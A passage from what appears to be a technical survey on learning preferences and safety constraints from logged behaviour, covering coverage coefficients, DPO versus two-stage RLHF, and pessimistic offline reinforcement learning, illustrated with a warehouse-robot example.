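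The learned reward was high at the goal but differed little between the unsafe cells and their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert. At that rate, 10,000 random runs by the expert would include about 2,460 unsafe ones, so the demonstrations must have been selected from the expert's successes. A company that keeps records only of completed deliveries makes the same selection, so its records can have this gap even if its robot is mediocre.

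Zhou and Li's remedy was to write the safety requirement as a formula. A program checked each learned policy against it and, if the policy failed, gave the learner examples of unsafe paths to avoid. With a 20% limit on the probability of entering an unsafe cell, the new policy's probability was 19.0%, and with a 5% limit it was 4.2%. This works well if someone can already specify which cells are unsafe, in which case the preference doesn't need to be discovered from data.

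### Inferring constraints from safe behaviour

Safe behaviour can still reveal a danger if someone gave up an advantage to avoid it. Suppose a human porter shares the user's preferences, and the developer already knows that she weights slowness at 1 and noise at 2. She takes route C, worth −4 to her, although D would be worth −3 if nearness to people didn't matter. If she chose well, her weight $w$ on nearness must be at least 1, which settles the question that the robot's log left open.

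*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) automates this reasoning. The method fits a model of how the environment responds to actions, slightly alters an expert's recorded actions inside that model, and looks for altered runs that would have earned more reward. If the expert was optimal and obeyed the constraint, any such run must break it, so the method can use these runs as unsafe examples. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method scored 0.425, although it also had data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the new method produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one.

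The speed-trained robot's log doesn't support this inference, because the robot had no information about the user's constraint. It avoids D because D is the slowest route, and it would do so whatever $w$ was. The method also requires the expert's reward to be known and the learned model to stay accurate away from the demonstrations.

Even with a suitable expert, the constraints can remain ambiguous. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that the usual approach picks a minimal set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a systematic confusion between a failure and the states that make it inevitable. A driver who must not hit a tree also has to avoid every position and speed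 from which hitting it is inevitable. Safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against hitting the tree from a rule against entering that larger region, because both lead to the same driving. In the paper's simulations, the inferred unsafe region was larger for a vehicle that was harder to control. A constraint learned from such a vehicle can therefore restrict a more agile one unnecessarily.

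Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, reduce the uncertainty by choosing new start and goal positions and obtaining demonstrations between them. Their method inferred constraints more accurately than one that picked the positions at random. In the warehouse, this would mean asking the porter to make the trips where her choice of route would reveal the most.

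### What a clumsier agent reveals

A less competent data policy may reveal preferences that a competent one hides. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from simulated driving. A driver who plans well merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so their driving doesn't reveal whether they do. A driver who doesn't plan far ahead starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. In tests on small random environments, all but one of the simulated biases made the reward easier to infer at some strength, but only when the learner knew about the bias. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing from them.

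These drivers act on their own preferences, whereas a robot in a log doesn't act on its user's. But there are related results for demonstrators of different skill. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, showed that adding imperfect experts to an optimal one can greatly narrow the set of rewards that fit the data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the optimal expert and proved that sufficiently broad coverage can take its place. They also give a condition under which a new demonstrator is sure to narrow the set:

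$$\epsilon'<\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of state-action pairs already in the data, $\alpha$ is the share of time the newcomer spends outside $Z$, and $\epsilon'$ is the most by which the newcomer can fall short of the best policy, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1. If the data cover 100 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of their time outside them, $\epsilon'$ must be below 0.002.

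This guarantee therefore requires a new agent to visit states not yet covered, and the learner to know that this agent performs nearly as well as possible. Comparisons have an advantage here because the user judges the runs directly, so even a terrible run is informative once the user has compared it with a better one.

Developers often already have suitable recordings from earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues used data from weaker versions of an agent to predict which starting conditions would make the final version fail. In the median case, this method took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 to find a fall by the humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000 to find a crash by a simulated car. The method relies on weak and strong versions failing in related ways. If the weak robot tips over on ramps but the strong one fails only when its camera fogs up, the old recordings won't help.

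*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) also draws on an agent's wider experience. The researchers train a network to predict how many steps separate each state from an unsafe one, using data from many stages of learning so that the network doesn't fit only the narrow region that one policy visits. If an episode ends without a failure, they label all its states as safe. That is reasonable for an agent that fails often while learning. But if the rule were applied only to a competent robot's log, it would label nearly every state safe, including the edge of the loading dock.

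Data from an unskilled policy also has gaps, because a robot that seldom finishes a delivery gives the user few good deliveries to compare. The most useful log would therefore mix competent runs with early or deliberately varied ones.

### When an omission does no harm

An unknown preference about puddles doesn't matter if the new policy stays out of puddles too. More generally, a blind spot is harmless if every policy under consideration stays within the data policy's support $S$, where the two reward functions differ only by a constant.

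If a policy leaves $S$ with probability $\delta$, and the two functions differ outside $S$ by at most $M$ beyond that constant, the policy's expected reward is uncertain by up to $\delta M$. With $\delta=0.001$ and $M=10$, this bound is 0.01, which is too small to affect most decisions. With $M=10{,}000$, it is 10. A developer can usually ignore a missing preference about where to put the crate in an unusual situation, but not one about whether to keep driving when somebody is trapped underneath.

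A change of objective can end this protection. The robot avoids puddles because slipping slows it down. If the developer replaces speed with a learned reward for quiet, and swerving makes the wheels squeal, the robot may start driving through puddles. The user's labels record no objection to this because none of them cover puddles. Similarly, Zhou and Li's learner entered the unsafe cells because its new reward gave it too little reason to avoid them. Keeping the speed objective alongside the learned reward would preserve some of the avoidance if speed still carried enough weight.

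A change of environment can have the same effect even if the objective stays the same. ALVINN's problems began when the van turned round. In the warehouse, heavier crates might have this effect. A fully loaded robot may be unable to swerve in time and end up in a puddle, where nothing in its training covers what the user wants it to do next.

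## How much of the desired behaviour the data must contain

A developer who wants to change an agent's behaviour needs to know whether the log contains enough of the new behaviour to learn from. Researchers measure this with a *concentrability coefficient*, which compares a target policy's behaviour with the data. A larger coefficient means worse coverage. The coefficient has several versions, and their values can differ greatly on the same log.

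### The density ratio

The simplest version divides how often the target policy does something by how often the data policy does it, and takes the largest such ratio:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi$ and $d^D$ are the visitation distributions of the target and the data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as 0 and any other number divided by 0 as infinity. In the warehouse, where a run is a single choice of route, a policy that always takes route A has a coefficient of 1/0.70, or about 1.4. The coefficient is 4 for B, 20 for C and infinite for D.

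The ratio limits how much an error can grow between the data and the target. Suppose a reward model's average squared error over the logged runs is 0.01. At worst, all of that error falls on route C, which makes up 5% of the runs, and the average squared error on C is 0.2, or 20 times the overall average. For route D there is no limit. In a typical guarantee, the final error shrinks as $\sqrt{r/n}$, where $r$ is the ratio and $n$ is the amount of data, so a ratio of 20 requires 20 times as much data as a ratio of 1 to reach the same error.

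Training a robot to be more competent makes this worse. As the robot in the earlier example settles on its fastest route, the coefficient for C rises from 20 to 222 and then to 39,000. If the robot has no randomness left, the coefficient is infinite for any policy that does anything new.

The maximum doesn't distinguish a policy that takes route D once in a thousand runs from one that always takes it, since both get an infinite coefficient. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) instead average the ratio over the target policy's behaviour. A policy that splits its runs evenly between B and C then has a coefficient of 6 rather than 10, but a policy that takes D even occasionally still has an infinite one.

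*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports two results about this coefficient that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 for agents that observe their rewards directly. If the coefficient is finite for the best policy, enough data will bring the learner as close to that policy as desired. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the data policy. The second result describes the worst case, so improvement may still be possible in a particular case. In the warehouse, the developer can beat the speed-trained robot by switching to C, whether or not D would have been better still. Theorists still assume a finite coefficient, as in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026).

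### Covering one policy or all of them

*Single-policy coverage* requires a finite coefficient for one chosen policy, often the best one. *All-policy coverage* requires a finite coefficient for every policy the agent might adopt. The warehouse log has single-policy coverage of "always take C" but lacks all-policy coverage because of D. If the owner fences off D, the log has both, with a coefficient of 20.

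The stronger condition matters because ordinary training picks whichever policy has the highest estimated reward. An accurate estimate for C can still be lower than an inaccurate estimate for D, as happened when the fitting procedure left $w$ at zero. Pessimistic methods lower the estimated reward of policies that the data cover poorly, so single-policy coverage can be enough for them.

All-policy coverage can be unattainable however carefully someone collects the data. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two choices at each of 10 steps, there are 1,024 paths. The data must give at least one of them a probability of 1/1,024 or less, so the policy that follows that path has a coefficient of at least 1,024.

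### Covering features instead of routes

The density ratio treats each route as unrelated to the others, whereas a reward model can use what it learned on one route to score another. The linear version of the coefficient takes this into account. Zhu and colleagues, whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ appeared earlier, use

$$C_{\text{lin}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v},\qquad v=\mathbb E_{\pi}[\phi(\tau)]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\phi(\tau)]$$

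The vector $v$ is the difference between the target policy's average features and those of a reference policy. The coefficient is small if the labelled pairs often differ in the direction of $v$, and large if they rarely do. If $v$ has any component in the null space of $\Sigma$, the coefficient is infinite. Otherwise the calculation can leave the null space out.

With the speed-trained robot as the reference, the average logged run has a slowness of 0.35, a noise of 2.65 and a nearness to people of 0. Route C differs from this average by $(1.65,-1.65,0)$, which is a multiple of the only direction in which the labelled pairs vary. Route D differs from it by $(2.65,-2.65,1)$, and the last component, nearness to people, lies in the null space.

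| Route | Features (slowness, noise, nearness) | Density ratio | Linear coefficient, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 1, 2, 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| C | 2, 1, 0 | 20 | 4.2 |
| D | 3, 0, 1 | infinite | infinite |
| E | 5, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite |
| F | 3, 0, 0 | infinite | 10.7 |

The table squares the linear coefficient because the number of labels needed is proportional to that square, as it is to the density ratio. A new route, F, resembles D but stays away from people. The robot has never taken F, but the developer can predict how the user would rate it because it continues the trade of noise for slowness seen in A, B and C. Route E, which is silent but very slow, also has no new feature. However, its slowness and noise add up to 5 instead of 3, so its value depends on the part of the weights that the comparisons did not determine.

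Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that a language model can benefit in the same way. In their example, the best answer never appears in the data, but the answers that do appear cover all the relevant feature directions. Training can then make the unseen answer more likely while making every answer in the data less likely. They add that a small error in the learned weights may instead promote another answer with almost the same features, which would be nearly as good.

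### A coefficient for comparisons

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to any kind of reward model. Let $r^*$ be the person's true reward and $r$ a candidate from the class $\mathcal G$ of reward functions that the developer is willing to consider. The candidate's error about the gap between two trajectories is

$$\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')=\big[r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')\big]-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]$$

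and the coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}$$

The coefficient is the largest ratio that any candidate reward function in the class can reach. The numerator is the amount by which the candidate understates the target policy's lead over a reference policy. The denominator is the candidate's typical error on the labelled pairs, whose two trajectories come from the distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The coefficient is large when some candidate is nearly right on the labelled pairs but badly understates the target policy's lead.

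The coefficient would be useless without the reference policy. The earlier users with weights 1, 2 and 10 and with weights 4, 5 and 10 give identical labels but value route C at −4 and −13, so the denominator is zero while the error about C is 9. The ratio would be infinite however often that route appeared in the log. The speed-trained robot's average reward is −5.65 for the first user and −14.65 for the second, and subtracting it leaves route C with a lead of 1.65 for both. A usable measure of coverage therefore has to be based on differences in reward, as comparisons are.

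If the target is the reference policy, the coefficient $C_r$ is zero. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the data as the reference, so that their pessimistic algorithm, FREEHAND, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the logged behaviour. With that choice, $C_r$ is at most the square root of the density ratio for whole trajectories, and equals it only in the worst case, such as when the class contains every possible reward function.

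The guarantee also depends on how much the rewards of two runs can differ. When one run is far better than another, the person picks it almost every time, so the answers no longer show the size of the gap. The guarantee accounts for this with a factor $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible gaps. This factor is 9.5 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. So even a log that covers the target well can require a great many labels.

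### Covering every step but not the run

In the warehouse a run was a single choice, so steps and runs were the same. Suppose instead that the data come from a robot that turns left or right at random at each of 10 junctions, and that the user wants it always to turn left. At each junction, the target turns left twice as often as the robot does in the data, so the per-step coefficient is 2. The chance of ten left turns in a row is $1/2^{10}$, so the per-trajectory coefficient is 1,024. In general, a per-step coefficient of $C$ can coexist with a per-trajectory coefficient of $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Zhan and colleagues use a more extreme example to prove that such a gap can arise. In their example, the target's trajectory never occurs in the data, so the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite.

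Which coefficient matters depends on what people judge. The per-step coefficient would usually be enough if people scored every step, but it may not be when they compare whole trajectories, even if the reward is a sum over steps. The proof uses a small example that is easy to adapt to the warehouse.

Suppose each delivery ends with two doorways, and the robot can beep or stay silent at each. In half of the recorded runs it beeps only at the first doorway, and in the other half only at the second. One user gives a point for each silent doorway, and another gives a point for each beep. Every recorded run is worth 1 to both users, so both choose at random between any two of them. But the first user's ideal run, with no beeps, is worth 2 to that user and 0 to the other, and the reverse is true of a run with two beeps.

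Each action occurs at each doorway in half of the runs, so the per-step coefficient is 2 for either user's ideal. However, the developer cannot tell the users apart from any number of comparisons, and the shortfalls of any policy for the two users add up to 2. This is a harmful blind spot, even though the log contains every individual action. Comparing short clips of one doorway would remove it.

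For cases in which the per-trajectory coefficient is at most $C$, Zhan and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{N}}\right\}$$

after $N$ comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to $C-1$. A coefficient of 1,024 can require about a thousand times as many as a coefficient of 2.

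### When covering the steps is enough

Two later papers found conditions under which trajectory comparisons don't carry this exponential cost. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that a reward model fitted only to the totals of whole trajectories can recover step rewards accurately enough to evaluate any policy with good per-step coverage. They extended the result to comparisons. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, then gave a pessimistic algorithm that needs per-step coverage of only the best policy. Its shortfall, apart from constants that depend on how people choose, is of the order of

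$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}}{n}}$$

where $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the per-step coefficient.

Their result assumes that rewards add up over steps and that a single Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, produced all the trajectories. The doorway log violates the second condition. Whether the robot beeps at the second doorway depends on what it did at the first, which is why the two users' opposite rewards always cancel. A robot that decided independently at each doorway would stay silent at both on a quarter of its runs and beep at both on another quarter, and comparing those runs would immediately distinguish the two users. Adding the robot's memory of the first doorway to the state doesn't help, because silence at the second doorway after silence at the first would then be a combination of state and action that never occurs, making the per-step coefficient infinite.

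A developer could break this condition without noticing. For example, one version of the robot's software might beep only at the first doorway and the next version only at the second. Each version is a Markov policy, but pooling their logs produces exactly the doorway log.

Under these conditions, a learner that sees only totals can still need more trajectories than one that sees every step's reward. Ren and Xie prove that a learner given one numerical score per trajectory can need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound for learners that see every step's reward is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For 10 steps, the difference is a factor of about 10, compared with 1,024 in the junction example.

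The assumption that rewards add up is more worrying for safety preferences. Someone shipping glassware may care only that nothing goes wrong at any stage. Ren and Xie show that learning such an all-or-nothing goal from overall results can take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for tasks of $H$ steps, even with a per-step coefficient of at most 2. In their hard case, nearly every recorded run contains at least one wrong step, so nearly all get the same label. Getting the error below 1/8 takes at least 256 trajectories for 10 steps, and about 268 million for 30. Labelling each stage separately would avoid the problem.

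### A lower bound for any offline learner

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a limit for every method that learns only from comparisons of a fixed policy's answers, so the shortfalls above need not be due to unsophisticated algorithms. Their measure of coverage, $C$, is how many times more the answers' features vary under the target policy than under the fixed one, in the direction where that ratio is greatest. After $n$ comparisons, the learned policy's distance from the target is at least of the order of $C/n$, up to a cap that depends on the number of possible answers.

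In the hard case, a language model answers a single prompt and strongly favours one answer, while the target spreads its choices almost evenly. If the model is $e^R$ times as likely to give the favoured answer as any one alternative, $C$ grows like $e^R$, which is about 22,000 at $R=10$. Most labelled pairs contain the favoured answer twice, and very few compare two of the alternatives, about which the learner has the least information.

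The bound describes the worst problem in a family, so an ordinary dataset may be much easier to learn from. Unlike in a blind spot, every answer has some chance of appearing, so enough labels would eventually settle every question. The bound does not apply to a learner that keeps collecting comparisons from its updated policy, because the alternatives soon become common in its data.

### Fitting a policy directly or through a reward model

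For language models, the coverage a developer needs also depends on the training method. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy until its own probabilities predict the recorded comparisons. It treats

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages changes to it. The older method has two stages. The developer fits a reward model, then repeatedly samples answers from the current policy and scores them, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Researchers often call the second stage "online" because the answers are fresh, but in this comparison people supply no new labels.

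Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs *global coverage*, meaning that the density ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays below a fixed limit for every possible policy. The two-stage method needs only *partial coverage*, which requires such a limit only for policies whose penalty is small enough. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's own answers.

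The difference comes from answers outside the data. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third, and that people like the first two equally. A new policy that gives the three answers 5%, 5% and 90% of the time still predicts those labels perfectly, because it makes both recorded answers ten times rarer and so keeps their implied rewards equal. The comparisons determine the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities but not how much probability goes to the third. Similarly, if a robot were trained by DPO on routes A, B and C, the labels would not determine how often it should take D.

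The proof in Song and colleagues rules out such a large shift by assuming that the implied rewards are almost right in absolute terms, which comparisons cannot ensure. A little probability can still go to the third answer. Because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives that answer, the KL penalty becomes infinite and the policy's overall score is minus infinity, even if the third answer is excellent. The theorem also shows only that such a policy can fit the data, not that training will find it.

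In the two-stage method, the penalty applies to whatever the current policy produces, so an answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives is ruled out. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, and its shortfall is at most a constant times

$$C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average squared error on the data and $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest density ratio within that KL limit. For DPO, the same bound holds with the global coefficient in place of $C_{\text{KL}}$. Song and colleagues also show that DPO would get by with partial coverage if it could discard every policy beyond the KL limit, so the penalty on fresh answers provides much of the protection. It protects the user by keeping the robot off route D, including when the user would have loved route D.

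Partial coverage can be a weak guarantee, because the average log ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities can be small even when some individual ratios are huge. An answer that the new policy gives 10% of the time can be 22,000 times more common than before and add only 1 to the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues showed that a different penalty fixes this. Their method changes one line of DPO so that the penalty grows with the ratio itself, and it needs only single-policy coverage. The need for global coverage is therefore a weakness of standard DPO that other direct methods can avoid. Their guarantee assumes that people's choices follow a reward function. They also prove that single-policy coverage is not enough when preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

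### Coverage in trained language models

These conditions look very demanding when compared with published training runs. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) find an average density ratio above $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, in a training run that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They also measure an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which supplied the answers for training the other. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings.

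Long answers explain much of this. If an answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the new policy only has to make each token about 13% more likely than before to reach a ratio of $e^{25}$. But the ratio can also be large for shorter answers. In the summarisation experiments of Song and colleagues, where answers had at most 53 tokens, the trained models ended with KL divergences of 27 to 69 from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average log ratio, so a value of 27 implies an average ratio of at least $e^{27}$, or about 500 billion.

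The results on per-step coverage don't remove this problem for language models. A robot can reach the same junction by many paths, but a language model's state is the entire text so far. At the last token, the state and action together contain the whole answer, so the per-step coefficient is as large as the per-trajectory one.

A coefficient of 72 billion makes a guarantee worthless, but it doesn't mean that training fails. The density ratio doesn't account for what a reward model can generalise from one answer to another, and developers have trained useful models at these distances. Feature-based coefficients can be far smaller, as Kim, Yun and colleagues note of their own measure. Calculating such a coefficient for a large neural network would require knowing which features the network will use for answers that nobody has labelled.

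### What a finite coefficient leaves open

Even for robots, a developer usually can't calculate the coefficient exactly. The density ratio depends on where the target policy would go, which depends on how the environment responds to actions the robot may have rarely tried. The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues also contains $r^*$, the reward the developer is trying to learn.

A finite coefficient is also relative to a target that somebody chose. The log's coverage of "always take C" lets the developer find out how much better C is than the robot's present behaviour, but it doesn't show whether D would be better still. If the developer settles for C, a user with $w=0$ loses a point on every run, yet the coefficient for C is the same for that user as for one who dreads the robot coming near.

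The choice of reward class can be more dangerous. If the developer leaves nearness to people out of the model, route D has the same features as route F, 3 and 0, and its squared coefficient falls from infinity to 10.7. The guarantee then seems to extend to D, but it requires the class to contain the user's true reward, and the class no longer does if the user cares about nearness.

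## What pessimistic learning guarantees and what it gives up

The speed-trained robot's log can't show whether the user minds a robot passing close by, but the developer still has to choose a route. Ordinary training maximises the fitted reward, so it treats a guess about $w$ as if the data supported it. *Pessimism* means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the data. It has three steps:

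1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the fitted one.
3. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any of these functions gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Jiang and Xie give a short proof that this works. Let $R(a)$ be the true reward of option $a$, and $R^-(a)$ the lowest reward that the data allow for it. Pessimism picks the option $\hat a$ with the highest $R^-$. If the set of reward functions includes the true one, then for any other option $a^*$

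$$R(\hat a)\ \ge\ R^-(\hat a)\ \ge\ R^-(a^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\ \le\ R(a^*)-R^-(a^*)$$

The loss compared with $a^*$ is at most the amount by which the learner underrates $a^*$. This bound doesn't depend on errors about the other options, so coverage of a single good policy can be enough. But if the data policy never tried $a^*$, $R^-(a^*)$ may be so low that the bound is almost useless.

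### The linear case

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues turn the three steps into a formula. They keep all weights within a distance $f$ of the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the labelled pairs defines this distance, so the weights can stray further in directions that the pairs rarely test. The worst case for a policy is then

$$\hat J(\pi)=v^\top\hat\theta-f\sqrt{v^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}v}$$

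where $v$ is again the difference between the policy's average features and those of a reference. The first term is the policy's fitted lead over the reference. The second is a penalty: $f$ times the linear coverage coefficient. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the penalty finite in the null space of $\Sigma$. With the $\lambda$ that Zhu and colleagues recommend, both $f$ and $\sqrt\lambda$ shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty therefore fades in directions that people keep comparing, but it stays the same size in directions they never compare.

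The paper demonstrates the benefit with four actions and a user whose true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The developer compares $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of $n$ queries, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the last one. The reference is $a_3$, whose features are all zero.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.46 | $c$ |
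| $a_2$ | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1.36 | $c$ |
| $a_3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $c/\sqrt n$ |

The user prefers $a_3$ to $a_2$, but under the Bradley-Terry formula still picks $a_2$ 27% of the time. When that happens, no other label offsets the effect on the first weight, so it rises to about 1.36, where the paper's limit on the size of the weights stops it. The greedy learner, which maximises the fitted reward, then chooses $a_1$ and loses 1.0 compared with $a_4$. Its average loss is therefore about 0.27 for large $n$, and further comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ don't reduce it because they only refine the second weight. Zhu and colleagues state the more cautious bound that the average loss is at least 0.1 at every sample size.

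The table's last column uses $f = c/\sqrt n$. The set contains the true first weight of −1 only if $c$ is at least 2.36. At that value, $a_1$ scores −0.9 and $a_2$ scores −1, so the pessimistic learner chooses neither. It chooses $a_3$ at first and switches to $a_4$ once $c/\sqrt n$ falls below 0.1, after about 560 comparisons. A larger $c$ would delay the switch. With high probability, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

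### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues extend the method to any class of reward functions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded answers most probable, then keeps every function whose log-likelihood is within a margin $\zeta$ of $\hat r$'s.

The slack grows slowly with the number of comparisons, while the shortfall of a function that mispredicts the labels grows in proportion to that number. In the warehouse, the shortfall of a candidate that predicts an even split between A and B grows by about 0.11 per comparison on average, reaching about 39 after 350 comparisons. A candidate with $w=10$ has the same shortfall as one with $w=0$, so pessimistic learning either keeps both or rules out both.

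FREEHAND then picks the policy with the greatest worst-case lead over a reference policy, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward. After $N$ comparisons, the shortfall from a target policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{c\;C_r^2\;\kappa^2\;\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is a policy's expected reward, $c$ is a numerical constant, $C_r$ is the coverage coefficient for comparisons, and $\kappa$ accounts for lopsided choices that hide the size of a gap. The number $\mathcal N$ measures the complexity of the reward class: it counts the pairs of upper and lower limits needed to enclose every candidate's predictions to within $1/N$. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the features therefore takes about twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy,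 and doubling $C_r$ takes four times as many.

The bound holds if the class contains the true reward and rewards are bounded. If the developer doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible environments and takes the worst case over both this set and the set of plausible rewards, which adds a second coverage term to the bound.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the last step as computationally intractable for general function classes and replace it with a game between two players who take turns. One player adjusts the reward function to reduce the current policy's reward advantage over the data, with a penalty for departing from the fitted reward. The other improves the policy against the adjusted reward. This version keeps a guarantee under trajectory coverage,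 and it performed about as well as the best existing methods in simulated control tasks.

### Choosing a route without knowing $w$

Suppose the developer knows only that $w$ lies between 0 and 10, and has enough comparisons to fix everything else that matters.

| Route | Reward if $w=0$ | Reward if $w=10$ | Worst reward | Greatest loss compared with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −6 | −6 | 3 |
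| B | −5 | −5 | −5 | 2 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| D | −3 | −13 | −13 | 9 |

A pessimistic learner picks route C. Compared with D, C gives the user 1 point less per run if $w=0$ and 9 points more if $w=10$, and the two routes tie at $w=1$. More comparisons from the log wouldn't change the choice, even if the user's $w$ is below 1 and D would be better for them.

The guarantee still holds because it compares C only with policies that the data cover. It limits the harm a blind spot can cause but doesn't recover the missing preference.

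The loss from pessimism depends on how common each kind of user is. If 95% of users have $w=0$ and 5% have $w=10$, D averages −3.5 and beats C, but a pessimistic learner still chooses C. A developer might accept that loss when the rare bad outcome is a collision, but not when it is a crate on the wrong side of a doorway.

Jiang and Xie also point out that there is more than one way to be pessimistic. A developer can maximise the worst reward, as above, or minimise the worst regret, which is the greatest possible loss compared with the best policy. If $w$ were known to lie between 0 and 1.5, a developer using the first rule would choose C, because D could score −4.5. Under the second rule, the developer would choose D, because it could score at most 0.5 less than C, whereas C could score 1 less than D. With the original range, the robot would take D on one run in ten under the second rule,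 because that mixture lowers the greatest average loss from 1 to 0.9. This is an odd result for a safety preference, because it deliberately exposes people to a risk that nobody has asked them about.

Pessimism also needs a safe option to fall back on. When the robot is already in a puddle, the log has no examples of stopping, backing out or driving on from there, and the worst case for each may be equally bad. Pessimism protects only against uncertainty that the reward class can express. If the developer had left nearness out of the model, even a pessimistic robot would take D once it had enough labels.

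### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic learner can behave well even if its reward contains no information about the task. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that had produced the data and a policy trained to imitate it. In some cases they even outperformed agents trained on the true reward, and they stayed upright for longer.

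The explanation has two parts. First, an agent that is pessimistic enough avoids actions that could take it outside its data, now or later. In effect, it maximises whatever reward it is given while staying inside the data, a tendency Li and colleagues call a *survival instinct*. Second, the data must have a *positive bias*, meaning that policies that stay inside the data and score well there on the wrong reward also score well on the true one. In the hopper data, a fall ended the recording, so the agent could stay inside the data for long only by staying upright.

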